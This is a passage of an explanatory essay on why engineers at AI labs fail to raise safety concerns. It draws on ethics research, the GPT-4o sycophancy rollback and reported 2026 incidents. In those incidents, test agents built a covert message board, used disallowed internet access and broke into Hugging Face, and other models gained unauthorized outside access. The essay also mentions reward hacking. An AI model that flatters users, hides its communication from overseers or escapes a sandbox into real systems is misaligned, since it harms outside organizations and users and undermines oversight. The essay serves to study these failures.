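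These correlations are modest. If half of a large group chose unethically, a correlation of −0.16 would mean that roughly 42% of the more advanced reasoners did so, compared with 58% of the rest. For principled climates, the split would be about 35% against 65%. A lab that tested applicants' moral reasoning to prevent silence would still hire many people who keep quiet and reject many who would have spoken up.

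Machiavellianism had almost as strong a correlation as a benevolent climate, and an egoistic climate had a weaker one than moral reasoning, so the figures don't show that workplaces generally matter more than people. They also come from different sets of studies, and Barends and colleagues note that some rest on small samples.

Kish-Gephart and colleagues were surprised to find that several factors predicted behavior better than they predicted intention. They suggested that people may act on an "ethical impulse" as well as an "ethical calculus". An earlier version of the analysis, *The Who, When, and Where of Unethical Choices*, reported the same pattern for most of the influences it covered and pointed to a possible "non-conscious or intuitive path". On this view, an engineer might close the window with the six logs without first intending to hide them, because nobody on the team stops to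 look at such things.

The gap between studies of intention and studies of behavior may also come from their methods. Studies of intention often ask people what they would do in an invented company, so the climate of their own workplace has little bearing on their answers. Studies of behavior often rely on a single survey, which inflates correlations. Either way, a lab that asked its engineers what they would do about a faulty model could underestimate how much these factors affect what they do.

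### Two separate effects or an interaction

Each of these correlations concerns only one factor. They suggest that people and workplaces both matter, but Treviño made the stronger claim that the effect of the workplace depends on the person, which statisticians call an interaction.

Suppose researchers know how often engineers flag a concern like the six false reports in two kinds of team, one hostile to bad news and one that supports people who bring it. The percentages are invented:

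| | Hostile team | Supportive team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two separate effects** | | | |
| Conventional engineers | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Principled engineers | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| **An interaction** | | | |
| Conventional engineers | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Principled engineers | 75% | 80% | 5 points |

The general formula for both cases is:

Percentage who flag = a + bP + cS + dPS

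P is 1 for principled engineers and 0 for conventional ones, and S is 1 for a supportive team and 0 for a hostile one. The first case is 30 + 30P + 20S. Because d is zero, a supportive team adds 20 points for both kinds of engineer. The second case is 20 + 55P + 50S − 45PS. Because d is −45, a supportive team adds 50 points for conventional engineers but only 5 for principled ones.

A lab would want to know which case it is in. In the first, hiring a principled engineer raises the chance of a report by 30 percentage points in both hostile and supportive teams. In the second, it raises the chance by 55 points in a hostile team but only 10 in a supportive one, so a lab that has made its teams supportive has much less need to hire unusually principled people.

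### Direct tests

Few studies have directly tested how personal traits and the work situation interact. *Research Note and Review of the Empirical Ethical Decision-Making Literature* (Lehnert, Park and Singh, 2014) reviewed 141 articles and found 30 studies in which one factor altered the effect of another, but not all of these paired a trait with a feature of the workplace. It listed ego strength, field dependence and locus of control among the factors that still needed more study, nearly three decades after Treviño proposed them.

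Treviño's own first attempt, an experiment with Stuart Youngblood in 1990, found no interaction between moral reasoning and what people expected the organization to reward. *Experimental Evidence Relating to the Person-Situation Interactionist Model of Ethical Decision Making* (Church, Gaa and colleagues, 2005) used experimental economics to study when people misrepresent information in business, and its results were ambiguous. The personal factor and one of two situational factors had significant effects. None of the interactions was significant by itself, but the statistical model as a whole was much more significant when they were included.

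*Bad Apples in Bad Barrels Revisited* (Ashkanasy, Windsor and Treviño, 2006) provides the clearest support. In the experiment, Australian MBA students, most of whom had jobs, played a sales manager answering twelve memos. One memo described an employee who discovered substandard and potentially fatal components in the company's products. In one version, the employee told only the chief executive, who rewarded this discretion with a promotion. In another, the employee alerted others in the company, and management tried to transfer him to a lesser job in an isolated town. A control group received a dull note about procedures instead.

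A different memo showed that a salesperson was paying kickbacks to customers. The students chose among responses ranging from destroying the records and ignoring the matter (1 point) to a formal investigation with disciplinary action (6 points). They also said whether they expected the company to condone unethical behavior, and took a short version of Rest's test. The analysis covered the 174 students who completed every part.

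Among students who strongly expected the company to condone such behavior, those with principled reasoning averaged 5.80 points and those with preconventional reasoning averaged 2.05. As this expectation rose, preconventional students chose less ethically, which fits Treviño's model. Principled students chose more ethically, although the model predicts that the expectation won't affect them. The expectation made no difference to conventional reasoners, who rank between the two groups.

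That last result is a problem for the idea that most engineers take their cue from their surroundings. Ashkanasy and colleagues offered a post hoc explanation that the kind of pressure matters. They argued that the memo gave information about rewards, while conventional reasoners attend more to powerful people. In earlier research by Windsor and Ashkanasy, auditors in the middle group had reacted most strongly to pressure from important clients. If this explanation is right, a launch bonus would mostly influence preconventional engineers, while a few words from a respected team lead would influence the much larger conventional group.

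The experiment has a more serious weakness. The researchers randomly assigned the memos, which changed what students expected of the company. But the memos had no direct effect on how students handled the kickbacks, and they did not interact with moral reasoning. Moral reasoning interacted only with the students' stated expectations, which the researchers had not randomly assigned. Principled students were also somewhat more likely to say that the company condoned unethical behavior. Perhaps that belief made them more determined to punish kickbacks, or perhaps people who care about ethics both notice bad signs and punish kickbacks.

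The study's correlation between moral reasoning and ethical choice was 0.71, more than four times the average in the 2010 meta-analysis, so these students may not be typical. The study also tested only some of the ways a company might influence behavior. McMahon (2000), in *The Effects of Cognitive Moral Development and Reinforcement Contingencies*, had pointed out that organizations can reward or punish either ethical or unethical behavior, which makes four combinations. Ashkanasy and colleagues tested only the two that encourage unethical behavior.

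Null results in this area are weak evidence too, because a small study could easily miss a real interaction. The interaction with expectations added about 7% to the variation that the analysis explained. Measurement errors also compound when researchers multiply two factors to test for an interaction. If two uncorrelated questionnaires have reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.75, the reliability of their product is only about 0.63.

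Tests of other traits give the general idea more support. According to Barends and colleagues, research that included a randomized trial found that people at risk of exclusion from their group were more likely to behave unethically on the organization's behalf, but only if belonging mattered to them. *Employee Machiavellianism to Unethical Behavior* (2016) similarly treated abusive supervision as a condition that might bring out an employee's manipulative side. Traits and workplaces therefore probably interact, but there is little evidence of this for moral reasoning, the trait at the center of Treviño's model. None of these tests involved a faulty AI model. The most detailed one concerned a colleague's kickbacks, which most people recognize as wrong without help.

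### Different people or different workplaces

Two labs might also differ in how often engineers raise concerns simply because they employ different people. The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organizations attract, select and keep particular kinds of people, and that much of what looks like an organization's influence comes from the traits of its members.

Suppose that 80% of cautious engineers and 30% of other engineers would flag the six false reports, wherever they worked. If 60 of one lab's 100 engineers are cautious, 60% of its engineers would flag them. If only 20 of another lab's 100 engineers are cautious, 40% would. The labs differ by 20 points even though the workplace has no effect on anyone. Their climate surveys would probably differ too, because cautious people tend to describe a workplace full of cautious people as careful. If ten of the second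 lab's cautious engineers then resigned, its figure would fall to about 36%, even though none of the remaining engineers had changed.

Ashkanasy and colleagues left open whether principled managers who consider their organization unethical stay, wait for better leadership, leave, or blow the whistle. Their experiment suggests that principled people resist most when they think the company condones bad conduct. If those people leave, the company loses their resistance from inside. This matters a great deal for AI labs, where some staff have left over safety.

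Hiring is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because experiments show that a change in situation can change how the same people behave. Barends and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Belle and Cantarelli that covered 137 experiments on unethical behavior. Monitoring people reduced such behavior by 0.84 standard deviations, a large effect. Most participants were students and most experiments took place in laboratories, so the size of the effect may be different at an AI lab.

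Most research on ethical climate can't show that climate causes conduct. Barends and colleagues give three conditions for a causal claim: the two things must vary together, the cause must come first, and researchers must rule out other plausible causes. A survey that measures climate and conduct on the same day meets only the first. Even if it could establish which came first, a lab's careful founders might explain both, because they might have hired honest people and written good rules.

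A lab could better separate the effects of hiring from those of the workplace by surveying engineers in their first week and again a year later. If recruits to two teams already differ when they arrive, hiring explains at least part of the gap between the teams. If they start alike and then diverge, the workplace is the more likely cause, provided the lab also follows up with those who left before the second survey.

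## When an odd model behavior is recognized as a safety issue

Engineers' traits and workplaces can affect how they handle a safety concern only after they recognize one. An engineer who mistakes the six false reports for an ordinary quality bug will add them to the bug queue and see nothing wrong with doing so. In *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* (1991), Thomas Jones tried to explain why people see some issues as moral and miss others. He objected that earlier models implied people would decide in the same way about stealing a few office supplies as about releasing a dangerous product. In his issue-contingent model, the features of the issue affect all four of Rest's steps, starting with recognition.

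### Six dimensions of moral intensity

Jones gave moral intensity six dimensions:

- **Magnitude of consequences:** the total harm or benefit to everyone affected.
- **Social consensus:** how far people agree that the act is wrong (or right).
- **Probability of effect:** how likely it is that the act will happen and cause the expected harm.
- **Temporal immediacy:** how soon the consequences will begin.
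- **Proximity:** how close the person deciding feels to those affected, whether socially, culturally, psychologically or physically.
- **Concentration of effect:** how few people bear a harm of a given total size.

He illustrated concentration with warranty claims. Refusing ten claims of $10,000 does the same total damage as refusing 10,000 claims of $10, but the harm is more concentrated, which makes the issue more intense.

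Jones expected people to recognize intense issues more often because their effects are more vivid. Intensity rises when one dimension rises and the others stay the same, but he gave no formula for combining them. Social consensus is one of the dimensions with the best evidence, since it correlated more strongly with unethical choice than Machiavellianism did in Kish-Gephart and colleagues' meta-analysis.

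The table shows how a busy engineer might score two model behaviors before a release, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score applies to the act of releasing the model with that behavior in place. The scores are invented, and the totals are only a convenience.

| Dimension | Flattery of users | False reports of completed work |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 2: most replies are only a little too warm | 3: mostly wasted hours, perhaps a fault in hospital software |
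| Social consensus | 2: people disagree about where kindness ends | 4: nearly everyone thinks it wrong to claim work one hasn't done |
| Probability | 2: few conversations lead to harm | 3: 1.5% of runs, unless the logs are faulty |
| Immediacy | 2: dependence builds over months | 3: the code fails when someone relies on it |
| Proximity | 1: the users are strangers | 2: the customers are strangers, but also programmers |
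| Concentration | 1: spread over a vast number of users | 2: spread over thousands of customers |
| **Total out of 30** | **10** | **17** |

Engineers would easily recognize a safety issue if a model gave a tester working instructions for a nerve agent, because the harm is obvious and almost everyone condemns it.

Flattery's low score is a poor measure of its total harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If flattery seriously harmed one user in 100,000, it would harm 5,000 people a week. A trial with 50,000 users would have a 61% chance of including none of them. Even if it included one, such as a person whom the model had encouraged to stop taking their medication, that user might well have rated the conversation highly. The harm is also more concentrated than the engineer scored it, since a few users would lose a great deal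 while most would lose nothing.

False reports score higher mainly because of social consensus. People already call it lying when someone claims to have done work they haven't done. But if the engineer writes "unreliable task summaries" in the bug tracker, the consensus disappears, because nobody thinks an unreliable summary is immoral. A bug also gets a severity rating and a place in a queue, so colleagues will compare it with other bugs and may never ask whether it should hold up the release.

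Research on moral intensity may overstate how readily engineers would recognize odd model behavior as a safety issue. Researchers often give participants a written scenario that already describes the harm, whereas an engineer has only logs, and nobody has been harmed yet.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that showed the lower-scoring of these behaviors, sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger,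 which it supplied. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Before the release, the company had run automated tests of skills and behavior, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, however, said its behavior "felt" slightly off.

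The testers worried mainly about a change in tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, though no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of that process.

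The testers passed on what they had noticed, so this was not silence in Morrison's sense. But they passed it on as a comment about style, which has almost no moral intensity because it involves no identifiable victim and people can reasonably disagree about tone.

OpenAI then had to choose between the positive metrics and what it called the "subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users had responded well, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

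The A/B test was weak evidence about sycophancy because it partly measured approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to please users would therefore score well on the test.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 10% of updates have a serious behavioral fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. When testers feel uneasy, the chance of a fault is:

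0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 23%

Suppose the A/B test also looks good. If the team believes that 90% of sound updates pass the test but only 20% of faulty ones do, its estimate of the chance of a fault falls from 23% to about 6%. But if the fault is sycophancy, and faulty updates pass as often as sound ones, the chance is still 23%. Even without having ignored anyone, the team would be about a quarter as worried as it should be.

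OpenAI's account omits the number of uneasy testers, their exact words, and whether any of them asked for a delay, so their warning may have been vaguer than it seems in hindsight. It also omits how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they felt uneasy about 60% of sound updates, the 23% would drop to 13%, and the decision to release would look more reasonable.

The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and consider an early trial for users who opted in. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop releases. The promise would help the engineer with the six false reports,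 who could now argue that deception is grounds for a delay, though the outcome would still depend on whoever decides on the release.

Outsiders also saw the episode as a bug. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed OpenAI's longer account and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". Treating the behavior as a bug helped in some ways after the release, since engineers are used to reversing a bad update quickly and explaining what went wrong, but thinking of it that way before the release had made it easier to let the update through.

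### When anomalies come to look normal

Testers noticed something unfamiliar in GPT-4o, but staff can also stop noticing a behavior because they have seen it too often. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

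Engineers had found gas damage to O-rings after earlier flights, beginning with the second shuttle flight in 1981. The design did not allow for such damage. Each time, they studied it, found an explanation, calculated that a safety margin remained and accepted the risk. As shuttles kept returning safely, they came to expect some damage. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She had first looked for managers who knowingly broke the rules, but found people who had mostly followed them.

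A run of harmless anomalies is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If an anomaly had a 10% chance of causing a disaster each time it occurred, there would still be a 12% chance of it occurring 20 times without causing a disaster.

The same drift can easily happen in model evaluation. Models often engage in reward hacking, earning a good score in a way their developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls this a long-standing problem and says the company has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. Fixing each case and carrying on is sensible, but it also resembles what the shuttle engineers did. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's lawsuit alleges OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) more than 80 times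 during testing. OpenAI responded that "every major AI lab" faces the problem, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Decoder noted that the evaluation organization METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, which gives OpenAI's claim some support, but staff can easily get used to a problem that every lab has.

The comparison with the shuttle fails in some respects. The O-rings were supposed to stay undamaged, so any damage was a departure from the design. Evaluators, by contrast, often try to provoke bad behavior, and a test that finds some has worked as intended. OpenAI also points out that developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts. Without an agreed idea of normal behavior, it is hard to tell when staff have begun to accept behavior they shouldn't.

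Models also change much faster than booster joints did. A behavior's harmless record in one model is weak evidence that it will be harmless in a model released six months later, so normalization may be more dangerous at a lab than it was at NASA. But a lab can search its old logs for behavior that staff once dismissed, while the shuttle engineers could inspect only the boosters they recovered from the sea.

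Perhaps the biggest difference is that everyone knew the shuttle had a crew, whereas an evaluation takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Staff who trust the sandbox have good reason to think nobody can get hurt, so even spectacular misbehavior rates low on Jones's dimensions of magnitude and probability of effect.

### What staff noticed in 2026

The sandbox failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Staff had seen some warning signs. The agents were supposed to work separately but had improvised a message board to communicate. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report and covers only what OpenAI staff noticed and did.

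| Date | What staff noticed | What they took it for | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | Not stated | Not stated |
| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to the test and the message board | Something that did not require stopping the test | Not stated |
| July 5 | An outage, and signs that someone or something had taken control of an internal software service | A security incident with a flaw to fix | The software's supplier, on July 6 |
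| July 19 and 20 | An alert about unusual account activity | Unexpected model behavior, then a likely link to the Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face, then the public on July 21 |

By the end of June, people at OpenAI had seen the message board on at least two occasions. Yet on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Dane Stuckey, the company's security chief, wrote that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point", WIRED reported. The magazine found it unclear why staff who knew about the board had apparently not flagged it to Stuckey and other executives, and OpenAI has not explained. The staff may have told somebody else, or thought that the relevant people already knew.

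There is no independent account of this part of the story. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on six days of work at OpenAI for METR. They studied what the agents did between July 7 and 13, and OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope. Their timeline includes the fact that OpenAI approved restarting experiments on July 7, after the outage, but they did not examine what the team in May had made of its discovery.

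Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits the OpenAI case better than her idea of normalization of deviance, which the published record doesn't establish. Structural secrecy means that the division of work within an organization can keep people from understanding what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Different groups at OpenAI may each have seen one strange thing once, whereas the engineers Vaughan studied saw the same damage repeatedly and revised their idea of what was acceptable. The decision on June 27 comes closest to normalization, because responders knew about the message board and still let the test continue. Without their reasons, we can't tell whether they had grown used to such behavior or simply trusted the sandbox.

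How staff classified the July 5 incident also mattered. An outage caused by a security flaw can be considered over once the flaw is repaired. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Testing resumed on July 7, and the main intrusion into Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the intrusion until about a week later. By then, Hugging Face had detected it independently and announced it.

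OpenAI later concluded that such behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognizing it can require several kinds of specialists. OpenAI's two accounts, both dated August 26, differ slightly about the missed signs. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have" done so.

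McKerchar notes in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that Anthropic's staff went back through old tests after OpenAI's disclosure. They reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. A fourth followed by September. Such a review can show what the models did, but not whether an employee had looked at one of those runs earlier and thought nothing of it. There is even less evidence than at OpenAI about when staff first noticed a warning sign, what they took it for and whom they told.

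Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents. The models had reached the internet because of a misconfiguration, and TechSpot reported that the company spoke of a "failure of operational security". In its September assessment, Anthropic also judged the models' behavior misaligned, which contradicted its July explanation, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. The company took weeks to settle on a description, even though it had the full logs and knew the outcome. An employee watching one run would have found it much harder. METR could ask employees what they saw, since Anthropic has agreed to give it access to them and they may share confidential information.

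### The case for measurable evidence

Labs have good reasons to want measurements before they delay a release or stop a test. A tester who liked the old model's style may find the new one slightly off even if it is better for users, whereas staff can repeat a measurement and compare it with the last release. Requiring measurements also restrains managers, who can't simply answer a measured rate of false reports by saying that the model feels fine.

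Stopping work can also be very expensive. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company cited "significant cost and delays to frontier research". If the lab paused training like this over every odd log, it would have little time for other work. Pausing a single test on June 27 would presumably have cost far less.

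The demand for numbers causes the most trouble when a behavior is new, because people can measure only what they have thought of measuring. It can also wrongly put the burden of proof on those who raise a concern. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he could not quantify his concern and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". The engineers felt they had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection.

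OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Under that rule, the responders on June 27 would have needed a reason to let the test continue, if someone had classed the alert as severe. The rule applies to automated alerts, so it would not directly help an engineer who only suspects a problem. OpenAI says its planned procedure for escalating misaligned behavior will also cover cases that employees detect.

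How much evidence a lab should require before delaying a release depends on how much harm the delay would do. If a delay were certain to expose any fault, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault multiplied by the harm from releasing it exceeded the harm from waiting. At the 23% chance in the invented example, a faulty release would have to do just over four times as much harm as the delay. At the mistaken 6%, it would have to do about 16 times as much. Delaying a chatbot update by a few days does so little harm that even a 6% chance of a fault might justify it.

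An uneasy tester doesn't need the power to cancel a release for the unease to be useful. It could be enough to trigger a short hold and a specific test. In the GPT-4o case, staff could have written 200 messages in which a user proposes something foolish, and counted how often the old and new versions agreed. If the old version agreed 10% of the time and the new one 25%, the gap would be about four standard errors, far too large to put down to chance. (These figures are also invented.)

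Someone would still have had to realize that they should measure how often the model agreed with users, and the description "slightly off" was little help. When a behavior bothers testers, labs could ask them what it might lead a user to do. An answer like "She might stop taking her medication" is much harder to classify as a matter of tone and style.

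## Rewards and punishments

An engineer who sees the six false reports as a safety issue still has to consider what will happen to whoever reports them. Few engineers have ever held up a release, so most judge the consequences by what happened to colleagues who tried. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this vicarious learning. From it, people form an outcome expectancy, a belief about what the organization will do to someone who acts in a given way, and they act on that belief when they face a similar decision.

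Engineers' beliefs about what happens to people who raise concerns can be badly wrong, because they hear about some outcomes and not others. Suppose a lab's engineers raised 20 concerns last year. In 18 cases, the safety team dealt with the concern and nothing happened to the engineer. One engineer received a private message of thanks, and another was moved to a duller team a month later, perhaps for unrelated reasons. At most 5% of the reports ended badly for the engineer. But if colleagues talk only about the transfer, every case they know of will seem to have ended badly.

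### Experiments with rewards and punishments

In a 1978 experiment, the management researchers W. Harvey Hegarty and Henry Sims had graduate business students run a simulated sales operation and decide repeatedly whether to pay kickbacks. The students paid more when kickbacks were profitable and less when they faced a threat of punishment. In the researchers' second experiment, published in 1979, a company policy against unethical conduct also reduced kickbacks.

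Those students faced the incentives themselves. Treviño and Youngblood wanted to know whether it was enough to read about what happened to someone else. For *Bad Apples in Bad Barrels* (1990), they gave 94 MBA students an in-basket exercise, a pile of memos and letters that a manager has to deal with. In one version, the students learned that the company had rewarded people who reported misconduct. In another, they learned that it had punished offenders. A control group read about neither. Two of the decisions in the pile were ethical ones, including one about a concealed change to a product. The counts by group cover 91 of the 94 students:

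| What the students read about | Students | Both choices ethical | Unethical choice on the product change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 13 (45%) | 12 |
| Reporters rewarded | 30 | 16 (53%) | 10 |
| Offenders punished | 32 | 21 (66%) | 11 |

Treviño and Youngblood's path analysis, a technique that estimates each link in a proposed chain of causes, supported only an indirect effect of reward, although punishment seems to have worked best. Reading about people who were rewarded for reporting changed what students expected the company to do, and those expectations were linked to their choices.

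The table and the path analysis are compatible. An indirect effect is the memo's effect on the expectation multiplied by the expectation's effect on the choice. Suppose, again with invented values, that the reward memo raises a student's expectation by 1 point on a seven-point scale, and that each point raises the chance of ethical choices by 8 percentage points. The indirect effect is then 8 percentage points, which is about the gap between the reward group and the controls. If the punishment memo raises the expectation by only 0.1 points, its indirect effect is less than 1 percentage point, and the other 20 percentage points of the punishment group's lead over the controls would have to be a direct effect.

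The study was too small to detect a direct effect of that size reliably. Judging from the counts in the table, the 95% interval for the difference between the punishment group and the controls runs from about 4 points worse to 45 points better. Even if the true difference were 21 points, groups of about 30 would produce a significant result less than half the time. Treviño and Youngblood would have needed about 86 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The link between expectations and choices was easier to detect because every student contributed to the estimate. So the experiment is some evidence that rewards work through expectations, but very weak evidence that punishment doesn't work.

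Of the 32 students in the punishment group, 21 made two ethical choices and the other 11 chose unethically on the product change. None chose unethically only on the other decision, while four students did in each of the other two groups. Punishing offenders may therefore have deterred misconduct on that decision but had almost no effect on the product change, though eight students are far too few to be sure.

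The reward result has the same weakness as Ashkanasy and colleagues' later experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned the memos but not the expectations. The analysis did account for students' moral reasoning and locus of control, both of which directly influenced decisions. Locus of control also influenced decisions indirectly, through expectations, which fits Daniel, the engineer who thinks the launch will go ahead whatever he writes.

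This may mean that labs should let staff see what happens to people who report concerns. However, the students knew from the memos what the company had rewarded or punished, while engineers in real workplaces often have only gossip to explain a promotion or transfer.

### Written codes and enforced codes

Many companies try to influence conduct by publishing a code. Kish-Gephart and colleagues found that having a code made almost no difference to unethical choice, but that enforcing one did. They found a correlation of about −0.41 between enforcement and unethical choice. If half of a large group chose unethically, this would mean that roughly 30% of people in organizations that enforce a code would have chosen unethically, compared with 70% of the rest. Employees usually judge for themselves whether their employer enforces its code, so part of the difference may reflect how much they trust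 the employer.

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, affects the decisions of people who write software. The ACM had just updated the code for the first time since 1992. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and decide what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on questions programmers had posted online. About half the participants, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

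The code had no significant effect on any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. This was still true when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page.

The test could have missed a modest effect. In the situation about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59% of those who didn't. The 95% interval for this 12-point difference is about −6 to 30 points. The professionals who didn't see the code received a general assurance about ethics, so both groups had reason to think the company cared. Most importantly, no one faced consequences for breaking the code, so the experiment resembled a company that has a code but does not enforce it.

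One result was more encouraging. The researchers asked participants whether they would write software to detect and evade a test, in a situation modeled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). Those 19 had, in effect, seen an offender punished, since the scandal had cost Volkswagen $30 billion by then. But the researchers did not choose who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

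The professionals' answers are more worrying for a lab, because 42 of the 105 (40%) said they would write the test-evading software, about twice the proportion of students. Only one of them mentioned the scandal, which suggests that some members of this paid panel were not reading closely. Even so, many experienced developers apparently think it is reasonable for an employer to ask them to defeat a test.

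### Launch dates and performance reviews

Rewards at work are mostly built into deadlines and performance reviews. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how these affect people who raise ethical problems. It is based on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Colleagues generally welcomed the idea of their work, but many of the interviewees found it hard to get anything done.

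Launch dates were one obstacle. Senior leaders set the dates, and product managers decided how to spend the time before them. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when a serious finding would threaten the launch. One interviewee, Sam, said nobody was hostile and people simply felt pressure "to get this thing out", but she thought arguing loudly for a delay was risky. The engineer with the six false reports is in the same position three weeks before release, because the finding would now cause problems for everyone nearby.

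Companies guide their decisions by a few "North Star" performance metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and people who improve them have a better chance of promotion. James, a former intern, had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost his company more than restricting it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Another interviewee, Dave, had heard that making ethics a North Star metric "would have just changed everything". Several of his peers were trying to devise such metrics but found it very hard to say what they should measure.

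The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 that when an employer can measure one task and not another, a strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other, even among people who care about both. As an invented example, suppose an hour of launch work adds 1 point to an engineer's review and an hour of extra testing adds 0.2, because reviewers cannot count faults that never reach customers. An engineer who spent 15 hours on 300 more test runs instead of launch work would score 12 points lower. If the lab doubled the reward for launch work and left the reward for testing unchanged, the difference would be 27 points, although nobody had told the engineer to test less.

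Frequent reorganizations make unrewarded work even less attractive. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. An engineer who delays a launch by reporting a problem may have a different manager by the next review, and that manager will see the late launch without knowing what the delay prevented.

Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed got around these obstacles by changing their language. Kate, who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. An engineer could similarly present the false reports as a reliability problem that will annoy customers. The launch team would probably listen sooner, but if it decided that customers would tolerate 1.5%, the engineer would have few arguments left.

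More recently, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) found the same complaints in interviews with AI and software engineers in start-ups, large technology companies, financial services and university research teams. Their paper, *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, reports that all the participants had "ethical awareness without ethical agency", meaning that they could see the harms but not act on them. Two of the five causes they identified concern rewards: leaders reward speed over rigor, and commercial pressure gradually wears down people's motivation to act ethically. One participant thought that colleagues' concerns were all valid and added, "I think none of them get raised."

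The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that lead researcher Alessia Vlasceanu concluded that more training for individual engineers would make no difference. That seems too strong. OpenAI's testers noticed that GPT-4o felt slightly off but did not identify sycophancy, and training might have helped them. People who have kept quiet also have an obvious motive to blame their workplace, and interviews can't easily show whether it was the cause or an excuse. The researchers plan a larger survey, which could at least show how common the problem is.

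*Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), another interview study of AI practitioners, distinguished people who wanted to act but couldn't from people who noticed a concern and passed it to someone else in the development chain. Changing the rewards would probably help both groups, but the second also needs someone who has agreed to receive their concerns.

These studies don't describe frontier labs very well. Ali and colleagues mostly heard about fairness and bias at companies with at least 6,000 employees. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Frontier labs also have staff whose whole job is to find dangerous behavior, so finding it counts as good work. The findings should apply better to product engineers, such as the one testing the coding model's speed.

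### Shares and exit agreements

Staff at AI labs often receive much of their pay in shares or similar rights, which vest (become theirs) over several years. An engineer therefore has a financial interest in the lab's value as well as in keeping the job. Most researchers who studied ethical climate did not have to consider this complication.

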